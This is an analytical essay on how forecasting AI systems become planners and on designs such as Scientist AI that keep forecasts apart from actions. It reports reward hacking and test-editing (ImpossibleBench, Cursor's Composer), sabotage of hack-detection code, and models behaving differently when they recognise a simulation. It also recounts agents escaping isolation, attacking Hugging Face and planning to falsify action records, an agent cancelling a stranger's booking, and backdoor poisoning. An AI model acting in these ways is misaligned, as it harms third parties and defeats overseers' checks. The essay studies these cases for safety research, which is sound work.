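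Real agents are also good at some things and bad at others. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) study suboptimal agents that act only on the current state and their goal. They prove that no limit below 100 percent on such an agent's failure rate holds for all its goals once they are deep enough. They therefore look for accurate models only around particular steps, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form in a web task, and prove a tighter bound on the model's error there. With P = 0.5, n = 51 and a failure rate of 1 percent, the error is at most 0.012, compared with 0.10 under Theorem 1. The agent can still succeed even if its model is completely wrong about other steps.

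Theorem 1 also guarantees little about rare effects. At Meta, one change in 590 causes a severe incident, and with n = 51 and δ = 0.2 the theorem allows an error more than five times that rate. So competence at long coding tasks is good evidence that an AI system has learned how compilers and tests behave, but weak evidence that it can foresee the rare dependencies behind Hyrum's law.

### Forecasting people who plan

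One argument that a good enough predictor is already a planner is that it has to predict people who plan. When a library's maintainers retire a function, one developer stays on the old version, another copies the function into her own code, and a company hires someone to rewrite its programs before an audit. Each of them acts on what they expect to happen. By Hyrum's law, almost any change to a popular library will affect some people like this, and a predictor that ignores their reasons will make mistakes when their circumstances change. So a predictor of downstream effects seems to need some component that works out which actions serve a given goal, and training for accuracy will favour predictors that have one.

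Many useful forecasts about people don't require working out what those people want or what they could do. Meta's formula predicted incidents from about a dozen features, and a maintainer can estimate how fast users will leave an old interface from how fast they left the last one. These methods are least reliable for changes unlike any in the record. If a library started charging for exports, a forecaster would have to consider what its users want and what else they could do. The argument that a good enough predictor is already a planner is therefore much stronger for unprecedented changes than for routine ones.

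Even then, containing a model of a planner is different from being one. A program that predicts a weak chess player's next move may have to search several moves ahead, as the player does, and it needs to represent the player's wish to win. But if the player is about to blunder, the program should predict the blunder, because its search is only for predicting what the player will do. Similarly, a predictor asked how a rival would respond to patch C might work out a clever plan for luring users away, then report a 60 percent chance that the rival will try it.

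A tester can check whether a system is forecasting or steering by changing the consequences of its answer without changing the correct answer. Suppose the maintainers will cancel a release if the system's forecast chance of breakage, assuming they release, is above 0.2. This rule doesn't change the chance that the release would break something, so a pure forecaster reports the same number with or without it. A system that estimates 0.3 but is steering toward the release will report a number below 0.2.

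A predictor that passes this test may still be risky because it contains working machinery for planning. Further training or an unusual prompt might lead the system to use that machinery to choose its own output. How likely this is depends on the training, and the chess example gives no reason to think accuracy alone would cause it.

### Choosing what to compute

A predictor with limited time has to choose what to examine. Suppose the date library has 30,000 dependants and the predictor can run the tests of only 200. It should run the most informative ones. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, learning the result of a test with an even chance of failing reduces the penalty by 0.69 on average, while learning the result of one with a 1 percent chance of failing reduces it by 0.056. A predictor that chooses tests this way is choosing actions by their expected outcomes. The If Anyone Builds It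 supplement uses a similar argument to claim that good prediction requires planning.

The argument shows at most that a predictor chooses actions that improve its own estimate. A system could be very good at choosing which file to read next and have no tendency to choose patches by their effects on users. Training might also teach it to make such choices by a fixed rule, such as "run the most popular dependants first", which works well without any forecast of what each test will reveal.

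The reply is weaker if the predictor can act outside its own computation. If it can order a canary release, training that rewards only accuracy gives it an incentive to try the patch on 5,000 people, even though some of their programs may fail. The predictor would be steering only toward knowledge, but that wouldn't reduce the harm to the affected users. How much a predictor plans actions in the world may therefore depend less on its accuracy than on which experiments its developers let it run.

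### Imitating planners

Language models learn from text that people wrote while pursuing their own plans, including design documents, bug discussions and commit histories. Suppose a model reads the history of a project whose maintainer has spent two years moving users to a proprietary storage format. The most probable next change might be to remove the export function. If the model predicts this change and a scaffold applies it, users can no longer export their data, even though nobody trained the model to lock them in.

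The goal in this case comes from the text the model is continuing. Given the history of a careful project, the same model would write careful patches. If the model accurately imitates a trustworthy person, its work should be about as safe as that person's. But a developer may not know whom the model is imitating. An attacker could publish repositories in which a rare text pattern comes just before harmful code, so that a model trained on them writes similar code whenever the pattern appears. Conditioning on a good result also favours whichever planners in the data tend to achieve it.

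Imitation weakens the distinction between containing a planner and being one. A good imitator adapts as the original would, so if the maintainer would write patch B on learning that dependants search the error text, the model will too. By the criterion of Kenton and colleagues, the whole system is then steering, because its choice of patch depends on what the patch would break. A report that "this maintainer would probably remove the export function" is a forecast, but if the scaffold removes the function because the model predicted it, the forecast also determines the action. The distinction therefore depends on how people use the output as well as on what the network computes.

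### Planning a word in advance

Researchers can test some of this directly, because they can read and alter the activity inside a network. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) recounts an experiment that researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the same year. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and traced the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that each stand for a concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The model normally ended that line with "a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead.

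*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two conditions. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write both that word and earlier words that prepare for it. Being able to read the later word from the network's activity is not enough. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, an observer could probably read the coming numbers from its activity, but counting this way takes no planning.

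In one test, the model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" next, it has to anticipate "accountant". Among the Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest correctly wrote "an" more than 80 percent of the time. Suppressing the features for the anticipated word made "an" less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely in cases where the model had failed.

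The same models planned much less in writing couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of the first line, the larger models used the new rhyme up to about 40 percent of the time. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach than the words they would have written without the change.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether language models use the information they contain about an upcoming rhyme. They trained simple classifiers to read the rhyme from a model's activity at the line break, and the classifiers worked in the largest models of three families. They then replaced that activity with activity from a run that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, the second line switched to the other rhyme in up to 63 percent of runs. The replacement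 had almost no effect in any other model, including one with 70 billion parameters, because those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line. The 63 percent figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast between the models is large. A network can hold accurate information about its future output at the line break without using it there, and larger models do not always use it more.

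These results also show how close forecasting and planning are in a language model. When the model reads a sentence that a person wrote, expecting "accountant" helps it predict "an", because the writer probably had the noun in mind. Pre-training rewards this forecast. When the model writes the sentence itself, the same expectation helps determine which words appear, so the forecast can serve as a plan. The argument about predicting planners therefore seems right on the scale of a few words.

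### Planning in code and in games

Nainani and colleagues looked for the same thing in code. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small model tuned to follow instructions, short Python exercises and analysed 60 that it solved. They counted the model as planning if a feature pointed to a later piece of code and if suppressing that feature early on changed the next token, removed the later piece and changed something between them.

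In one exercise, the model had to sort a list of school subjects and marks by the second item in each pair. Python counts from zero, so the correct line uses the number 1 for the second item. A feature for this 1 was already active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma that was needed only because the 1 would follow. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

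By these criteria the model planned in 13 exercises and improvised in 11. The other 36 had no clear classification. The base version, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 of the improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had fallen randomly among the 24 exercises, the chance of all six being planned ones would have been about 1 percent. The base version did plan, but sometimes toward the wrong target. In an exercise about a mathematical formula, it had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign. Suppressing the minus sign feature led it to the right formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improved the planning but did not create it.

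In all these cases, the model plans toward a piece of its own output. Planning a rhyme or an index helps it complete a poem or a function correctly, but nothing in the experiments depended on what happened after someone used the result. The experiments are evidence of planning within the interface contract, not of planning for downstream effects.

Game-playing networks come closer to steering toward outcomes, because their moves change a world outside their output, though a very small one. Bush and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, where one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. Its developers trained it by trial and error, without building in a model of the game. According to Nainani and colleagues, its internal activity encoded the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle. This is evidence that training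 for results can produce planning that no programmer wrote. It doesn't show that training for accurate forecasts would do the same, since the network was rewarded for solving puzzles.

A comparable experiment on downstream effects would use the two repositories that differ only in how dependants use error messages. Researchers would look for a feature that represents "dependants will break", suppress it before the system writes its patch, and see whether the patch changes along with the forecast. None of these studies tried this, and they used models much weaker than the best coding systems of late 2026. Those systems often write out their plans before they start coding, so a lack of hidden planning would not mean that they don't plan.

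Hanna and Ameisen suggest why hidden planning was so limited in the models they studied. During pre-training, a model that fails to predict "an" still receives the correct "an" from the training text before predicting the next word, so poor preparation does little harm to its later predictions. A model that learns from its own writing, as in some kinds of reinforcement learning, has to continue from its mistakes. They expect such a model to face more pressure to plan, but they did not compare the two kinds of training.

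## How optimization pressure joins forecasting to planning

Hanna and Ameisen expected models that learn from their own writing to plan more, and coding models now get a great deal of such training. Training is one way optimization pressure can connect a forecast to a choice. Search programs that run outside a model can also connect them by keeping whatever code scores well. Companies can too, when they let a model act on its forecasts because an agent is more useful to them than an adviser.

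### How training strengthens a forecast of the grader

Suppose a model is learning to fix bugs and earns one point whenever its patch passes the tests. For one hard bug, an honest repair passes 20 percent of the time, while a patch that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers always passes. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The model writes many patches for the bug, with some randomness.
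2. The grader runs the tests and gives each patch a 1 or a 0.
3. The training software works out how a small change to each connection in the network would alter the probability of each patch.
4. It adjusts every connection so that patches with high scores become more likely.

Say that an internal signal, f, is 1 when the model expects the grader to run only the tests it can see, and 0 otherwise. A connection of strength w leads from this signal to the choice of special-casing the tests, which the model currently does with probability π. The average change to w in one round is

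η × f × π(1 − π) × (r_special − r_honest),

where η is the step size and the two r's are the average scores of the two kinds of patch. The connection grows if the signal is active and special-casing scores better, as long as the model sometimes tries both. For the hard bug, the difference in scores is 0.8. For an easy bug that an honest repair fixes 95 percent of the time, it is 0.05, so with the same π the connection grows a sixteenth as fast. If the grader also runs hidden tests that special-casing fails, the difference is negative and the connection weakens.

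Training also adjusts the connections that produce f. More accurate forecasts of the grader lead to higher scores, so training can improve these forecasts without ever scoring them. It doesn't give this help to forecasts that can't affect the score, such as whether dependent code searches the text of an error message. A real network has no single labelled signal like f, but the same rule adjusts each of its connections.

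### Rewards that end at the test suite

By this formula, the pressure toward reward hacking is greatest on tasks that a model cannot do honestly. In 2025 Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini built the benchmark ImpossibleBench entirely from such tasks. They took ordinary programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification, either by altering one expected value or by adding a test that conflicted with an existing one. A model that follows the specification must fail these tests, so any model that passes has taken a shortcut.

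In ImpossibleBench, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of tasks taken from real software projects with one value in the tests altered. Some models edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognized particular inputs or redefined what it means for two values to be equal. On tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54 to 9 percent when the researchers let it stop and flag the task for a person. On shorter tasks, stricter instructions reduced its pass rate from roughly nine in ten to about one in a hundred. ImpossibleBench tests finished models, so its results can't show that training caused the behaviour. GPT-5 is also more than a year old.

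In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, also from 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid studied the training itself. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, for instance by ending the program with a success code before any test could fail.

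At about the same point, the model began to behave badly in situations outside its training. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of runs, although the training had never rewarded sabotage. In another version, the training prompts told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated almost every time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent. The same shortcuts earned the same points in both versions, so how far the bad behaviour spread depended on how the prompt described the cheating as well as on the score. The researchers deliberately taught the model the cheats and picked tasks where they would work, so the experiment shows that this can happen in training but doesn't measure how often.

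Commercial training has produced milder shortcuts that nobody taught. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains an agent named Composer to edit files and run commands. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes exercises in which an agent deletes a feature from a working program and Composer has to rewrite it. The reward is based on the program's original tests. In one exercise, Composer found a leftover cache, worked out its format, and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct an interface. Either method could help an engineer recover lost source code, but both defeat the purpose of the exercise. The reward is the same whether or not Composer uses such shortcuts, and it doesn't depend on what anyone would later do with the rebuilt feature.

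Cursor reports that reinforcement learning raised both the average result and the best of several attempts for the earlier Composer 2. The company thinks this suggests that the model learned new solutions rather than just favouring ones it already knew. If so, training does more than the conditioning rule, which only reweights the model's original habits. But reweighting could also produce both gains. If it raises the chance of success per attempt from 1 to 10 percent, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds rises from 8 to 57 percent.

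### Rewards that reach users

Cursor also trains models on how programmers react. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

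0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore scores best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25 percent chance of acceptance.

A developer could get the same behaviour from a separate forecast and a threshold. GitHub's Copilot seems to have worked this way in 2022, when Parth Thakkar found that it calculated a score from 11 features and hid any suggestion scoring below 15 percent. Jain guesses that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. With that design, engineers can read the forecast, check it against what users do, and move the threshold without retraining. Cursor instead trains a single network that combines the forecast with the choice. Jain writes that the model "presumably" represents the chance of acceptance internally, or at least whether it exceeds 25 percent, but that Cursor leaves this to the optimizer.

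According to Jain, the resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main improvement was fewer interruptions. The training method works properly only on examples from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each version and collect users' reactions before the next training step. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting reactions took one and a half to two hours.

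By March 2026, Cursor was training Composer in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers can simulate a programmer's computer quite faithfully but not the programmer, so Cursor takes rewards from real users. It can release a new version about every five hours. In a comparison on live users, a measure of how often Composer's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error.

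Composer learned two ways to exploit this reward. The first was to make broken tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which worked because Cursor initially discarded any example containing one. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a task with a 10 percent chance of success is worth −0.8 on average, while a discarded example counts as 0. Discarded examples produce no updates, so Cursor never directly rewarded a broken call. But lowering the probability of failed attempts raises the probability of everything else the model might do, including broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

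Composer's other exploit was to ask for clarification instead of attempting risky edits. It learned to do this because part of the reward depended on the edits it made, with no penalty for code it did not write. The share of responses that contained edits fell until engineers noticed and changed the reward.

Both exploits took advantage of Cursor's accounting rather than misleading users into being satisfied. Jackson and colleagues argue that users who are trying to get work done are harder to cheat than a benchmark. Users usually give feedback within an hour, so this is plausible for problems they notice by then. But suppose Composer suggests patch C, the private storage format, to the date library's maintainer, who finds it convenient and doesn't complain. The edit stays in the code, and is even more likely to stay once thousands of people have stored data that no other library can read.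 A reward for edits that persist can therefore favour edits that are hard to undo. Cursor hasn't reported this happening, and an hour of feedback would be too short to reward the lock-in that develops later.

The time between an agent's action and the feedback on it is likely to grow. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background while users check on them every few hours or less often, and they are adapting the training to evaluate agents on the complete result. Training could then reinforce an early step that improves the result only hours later.

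Training on real use also avoids a problem with simulations. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor says that the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and behaves differently when it does. The model may therefore behave well in a simulation because it has recognised that it is in one.

### Search outside the model

A system can also steer toward measured results without training a model on them. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores any version. Language models propose edits, the evaluator runs the edited programs, and the best go into a database. Later prompts include some of these programs, so the models build on them.

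Repeated selection is much more powerful than drawing many drafts and keeping the best. Suppose an excellent program requires five separate changes to the original, and a model has a one in 100 chance of proposing the next one. The chance that a single draft contains all five is one in ten billion. If each change improves the score by itself, the loop can keep it and look for the next, and needs about 500 drafts on average. If the score improves only once all five are in place, selection does not favor the first four. How far ahead the search can plan therefore depends on which intermediate steps the evaluator rewards.

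Google used AlphaEvolve to improve how it assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. The evaluator tested candidate rules in a simulator built from past workloads. Google reported that the winning rule recovers, on average, 0.7 percent of its worldwide computing resources. The system selected code for this downstream effect, but the language models that wrote the drafts did not need any goal concerning data centres, and their weights did not change. The optimization pressure ends when the loop stops, whereas habits that a model learns from training on scores carry over to its next task.

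The evaluator can be wrong here too. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in 2025 and found that it was good at exploiting flaws in their evaluators, such as a tolerance for rounding errors. They had to put considerable work into designing evaluators that it couldn't exploit. Google had a further safeguard with the data centres because the winning rule was a short formula that engineers could read before using it.

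### Tools and agents

A company can also keep the forecast separate and let a person decide. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this as an alternative to building AI agents. His example was Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it but does not drive the car. A "tool AI", as he called it, would work out which action best serves some measure and show a person that action and its likely consequences, whereas an agent would carry it out.

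Karnofsky's tool performs three of the four steps of planning. It generates possible plans, predicts their outcomes and evaluates them, leaving only execution to the user. A driver who follows every instruction without looking at the map adds little to the decision. Whether a tool is safer than an agent therefore depends on how often people examine the tool's advice and reject it.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay, "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", with two arguments that, despite the title, don't require an AI to want anything. The first is economic. A person who has to approve every action is slow and expensive, so businesses that let the system act will tend to outcompete those that don't. The second extends the argument that a good predictor has to choose what to compute. Gwern expects a system that learns from the results of such choices to become more intelligent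 than one that only predicts from the data it receives.

The economic part of Gwern's prediction has held up well in programming. Copilot in 2022 offered a few lines for the programmer to accept with a keypress, while Composer edits files and runs commands. Even the approval of risky steps is becoming automatic. OpenAI recommends a mode of Codex, its coding product, in which another model reviews actions that need elevated permissions and then blocks them or asks the user. Meta first used its incident forecasts to hold back risky changes during code freezes, and later to let safe ones through without a human reviewer. In both cases, the forecasting is still separate from the model that writes the code, so Gwern's prediction has come true more for the whole system than for each of its parts.

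The gym-booking case shows how small the step from tool to agent can be. Lu and Bengio report that the assistant was OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf, running Anthropic's Claude. A tool would only have reported that its user could move up the waitlist, but the agent found out that this was possible by cancelling a stranger's reservation. Lu and Bengio partly blame the booking service, which gave the agent access to operations that the service's normal interface did not show. The errand was ordinary, and no one was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But this is a single case from press reports, which do not establish how often such things happen or whether training on results made this one more likely.

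### An attack based on a check that did not exist

In July 2026 agents at OpenAI attacked another company after wrongly predicting how a grader would judge them. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the incident over six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

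OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared service. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. Their instructions said they would fail if they used any method other than the intended one, and they inferred from the ExploitGym paper that a model would read the record of their actions to check. So they began looking for ways to make a calculated flag look legitimate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to learn how the grader worked from records of other runs there.

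According to Lu and Bengio, the grader only checked whether the flag was correct, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had. A more accurate forecast would have led to ordinary cheating on a benchmark, while the mistaken one made breaking into another company's systems seem worthwhile.

OpenAI's technical report gives a simpler motive, that the agents were trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues' explanation better fits what the agents already knew, since they could calculate flags and many were confident that their tasks had no proper solution. On either account, the agents chose the attack for its expected effect on their scores. One could test this by running the agents again and telling some of them that the grader only compares flags. If those agents lost interest in the attack, it would mean that their forecast of its effect had motivated it. Wijk and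 colleagues could not run this test because they had no access to the model behind most of the activity.

Some of what the agents did is hard to explain as the pursuit of a higher score. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to make them fail their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' written reasoning showed a general inclination to help peers. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication grew out of training in which agents had an official tool for working together and benefited from using it. The agents' view of the grader was also inconsistent. Many wanted to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their recorded reasoning, which a grader with full access could also have read.

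OpenAI's review of the training gives some support to the account based on the formula. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library by sending inputs to a hidden copy and observing the outputs. It found a flaw that gave it access to the hidden copy, submitted the original code, and was rewarded. In another task, an agent had to make a post on a simulated website show a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time, and was rewarded. OpenAI found that cheating and this kind of probing became more common during training that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. This increase doesn't establish which rewards caused it. OpenAI would have to compare the training with a similar run in which such shortcuts earned no reward.

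The conditions were unusual, which limits what we can infer about ordinary coding agents. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, some for days, and those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the main model was internal-only and that the models had reduced safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the same kind of test used the instructions and scaffold that its customers get.

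The investigation was also limited because Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers caught it making errors. It is unknown how often ordinary agents would do something similar, though the rate is probably far lower. But impossible requests and missing tools are also common in everyday programming, and the reduction OpenAI measured came from the model's surroundings, which a customer may change.

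### Strong search and the reach of the reward

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that the danger comes from effective search itself, whatever kind of system performs it. He imagines a mindless device that outputs whatever would lead to the most paperclips. If harming people would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and a strong enough search will find it. He therefore sees only a small gain in safety from a system that plans for hypothetical situations, because someone can give it the real situation without changing anything inside it. He also expects hard optimization to produce general skills; for example, a system that learned to drive only red cars would have nearly everything it needed to drive blue ones.

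*Two Tales of AI Takeover* grants that useful AI systems will pursue goals and get around obstacles, but denies that this gives them a fixed preference about the future that persists across tasks. An assistant might spend days making sure that its user gets to a meeting on Thursday, then turn to a scientific question with no further interest in the meeting, because each goal came from the prompt. During training, a lasting goal of the model's own would compete with whatever earns the reward, so training should tend to remove it. The essay also notes that one can describe any behaviour after the fact as maximizing something, but this doesn't mean that the system represents that quantity and plans to increase it.

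When rewards end at a test suite, the evidence favours the view that systems aim to pass the tests. None of these experiments found a coding model that had developed its own goal for what happens to its code after release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face appear, from their reasoning, to have been seeking a passing score for themselves and their peers. Training a model on feature-deletion exercises gives it no obvious reason to aim for the adoption of patch C.

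The evidence favours Yudkowsky about the means. A score depends on everything that can change it, including the test files, the grader, the record of the agent's actions and, as the agents mistakenly believed, a server at another company. So even if pressure strengthens only what the reward covers, a narrow reward, such as one covering only a few tests, gives little protection when an agent has many ways to act and cannot earn the reward by the intended route. The ExploitGym grader compared two pieces of text, and the agents' search for a way to satisfy it still spread across the internet.

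Optimization pressure also strengthens some behaviour that the reward does not cover. Anthropic's model sabotaged research without being rewarded for it, and other agents sacrificed their own scores. In both cases, though, the new behaviour was related to something training had encouraged, which was cheating in the first case and cooperation in the second. Anthropic was able to reduce the spread from cheating to sabotage by changing how the prompts described the cheating. That would be surprising if strong optimization led to the same general planner regardless of such details. Yudkowsky could answer that these systems are still far weaker than the ones he has in mind.

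Once rewards depend on users' reactions over minutes or hours, the two positions lead to much the same prediction. Even on the sceptical view, training should then strengthen computations that influence those reactions. It is uncertain whether this has led models to manipulate users. Cursor has described only exploits of its own record-keeping, but a company is less likely to notice an exploit that leaves its users content. Some training methods, such as MONA, deliberately limit how far into the future the rewarded consequences can extend.

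None of these companies reports rewarding a coding model for effects that take months or years, such as revenue from users who can no longer leave. Such a reward would arrive long after the company had replaced the model. A model could still plan that far ahead because a user asked it to, or because it was imitating a person who plans that way. The experiments give little reason to expect a model to do so on its own, but they haven't tested for it. However, a search loop that used a long-range forecast to evaluate code wouldn't have to wait years for the actual effects.

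## Designs that keep the forecast apart from the choice

If optimization pressure connects forecasts to choices, developers could try to avoid applying that pressure to the forecast, or limit how far ahead it reaches. Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a design in which training does not reward a predictor for the effects of its answers, and other software takes all the actions. MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, trains an agent to act but never rewards it for the later results of its actions.

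### A predictor, a scaffold and a guardrail

The predictor in Scientist AI answers questions of the form "how likely is y, given x?", where x and y are statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. It learns from a fixed set of n records, D_n, and its training aims at

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n).

This is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from starting with broad prior beliefs, P_0, and updating them correctly on the records. No computer can calculate it exactly for questions this general, so the trained predictor, Q, only approximates it.

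For hard questions, a second network called the Explainer proposes a set of intermediate statements. If the question is whether patch A will break a dependant, the Explainer might propose "some dependants search the error text". The predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages over several such sets.

The scaffold pursues the user's goal, calls the predictor and other tools, and acts. Before each action, the predictor estimates how much the action would raise the chance of a harm that people have defined, and the scaffold withholds the action if the rise reaches a threshold. This is the veto rule again, with a predictor that developers train separately from whatever proposes the actions.

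### Turning text into evidence

A language model that continues a project's history can adopt the goals of the people who wrote it. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this by labelling every record before training. Direct measurements, outputs of programs that someone ran, and proven statements are labelled as factual observations. Almost everything else is labelled as a communication act, which records that a particular source said something on a particular date.

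When the developers of a Go library give a release a version number that marks it as safe, for example, the only recorded fact is that they gave it that number. That the release breaks nothing is a separate statement, which the Explainer must include among the possible explanations of the developers' claim. More than a quarter of Go upgrades numbered as safe contained a breaking change, so an accurate predictor would treat the number as weak evidence. The result of running the tests of a program that depends on the library, however, would count as a fact.

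Bengio and colleagues give requirements for this labelling but no algorithm, and many cases in software are hard to label. For example, Meta's incident records name the change that caused each failure, but experts inferred the cause. Source code is mostly neither a claim nor a measurement. If a developer used an existing language model to label the data, the model's errors could enter the labelled data. The developer would also have to train the predictor from scratch, because the design doesn't allow it to begin as a pre-trained language model.

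The approach also assumes that the predictor will learn to distinguish "this patch is safe" from "people say this patch is safe", even in fields where nearly all the records are people's statements. One could test this by asking the predictor about both claims for patches whose developers were wrong about whether they were safe.

### Training without a stake in the results

Consequence-invariant training begins with Requirement 3.36. The training objective, the rule for updating the network, and the rule for choosing which saved version to keep must not reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor because of the downstream consequences of deploying its answers. This applies to actual, predicted and desired consequences.

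Training can therefore penalize a predictor for misjudging what an outage would do, but not for giving an answer that led to an outage. Cursor's method of rewarding suggestions that users accept would break this requirement. So would releasing several predictors and keeping the one whose customers had the fewest incidents, even if each had been trained flawlessly. Companies that compare versions on live users might find this kind of selection hard to give up. They can still add later observations to the data, but only as ordinary records for a new training run.

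Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance as a mathematical symmetry. Let σ be a way of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past alone and doesn't change any prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails on every future toss of a fair coin. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

The training objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ), where σQ is the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the relabelled one. The training steps must have the same symmetry. An objective that favoured predictors whose answers made heads more likely would not be consequence-invariant, because swapping the labels would make it favour tails.

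The exact posterior always has this symmetry, because the relabelling changes neither the records nor the prior. A half-trained network will make asymmetric errors, so the design requires only the objective and the training process to be symmetric. An outsider would find it very hard to verify from the predictor's answers that they are.

### A random walk that follows its forecast

One of the paper's examples shows what the symmetry rules out. A counter starts at zero and moves one step right or left each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the predictor's published forecast, but never goes below 1/4 or above 3/4. (The printed formula has its inequality reversed, which would make only a forecast of 1/2 come true.) Every forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is correct once published, so the predictor could steer the counter in either direction and still have a perfect record.

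Suppose a predictor's forecasts pull the counter toward +3 by giving a right step a 3/4 chance when the counter is below 3 and a 1/4 chance when it is above 3. Swapping right and left in all future steps is an allowed relabelling, so an invariant predictor's chances of a right step at positions z and −z must always add up to 1. This predictor's chances at 1 and −1 are both 3/4 and add up to 1.5, so it is not invariant.

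Suppose the forecasts pull the counter toward zero. The chance of an increase is 1/4 at 1 and 3/4 at −1, so the predictor passes even though it is steering. After 100 steps, the counter is within two steps of zero 96 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent if every forecast is 1/2. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry gives no protection when the target is its own mirror image. In another version, the counter moves around a ring from a random starting point. No position on the ring is special, so an invariant predictor can't pull the counter toward any of them.

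The protection therefore depends on whether a harm has counterparts that were equally likely beforehand and that the predictor's language can describe. If two new storage formats had identical prospects, an invariant predictor could not favour one of them. The harm "users can no longer leave the date library" has no obvious counterpart of this kind, because being free to leave isn't the same situation with the labels swapped. Bengio and colleagues call this limit critical but do not analyse it.

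### Forecasts that change what they predict

Ordinary forecasts can also affect what they predict. If the date library's maintainer announces that a release will probably break programs, some users will delay upgrading, and fewer programs will break. A published forecast q is consistent with its own effects if

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

which means that the predictor would still give the answer q after taking into account that people will read it.

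Suppose a maintainer publishes a forecast q of the chance that some dependant breaks, and the actual chance is 0.6 − 0.5q because a higher forecast makes more people wait. Publishing 0.6, which would be correct if nobody read it, lowers the chance to 0.3 and makes the forecast wrong. Publishing 0.4 gives a chance of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, which matches the forecast.

Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate once people responded to it. Suppose companies will abandon a library whenever its forecast chance of collapse is above one half. The true chance might then be 0.9 after a high forecast and 0.1 after a low one, so a forecast of either 0.9 or 0.1 would be accurate. In Scientist AI, the scaffold has to choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as lower predicted harm. This choice openly steers the outcome, but the predictor's training still doesn't reward either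 future.

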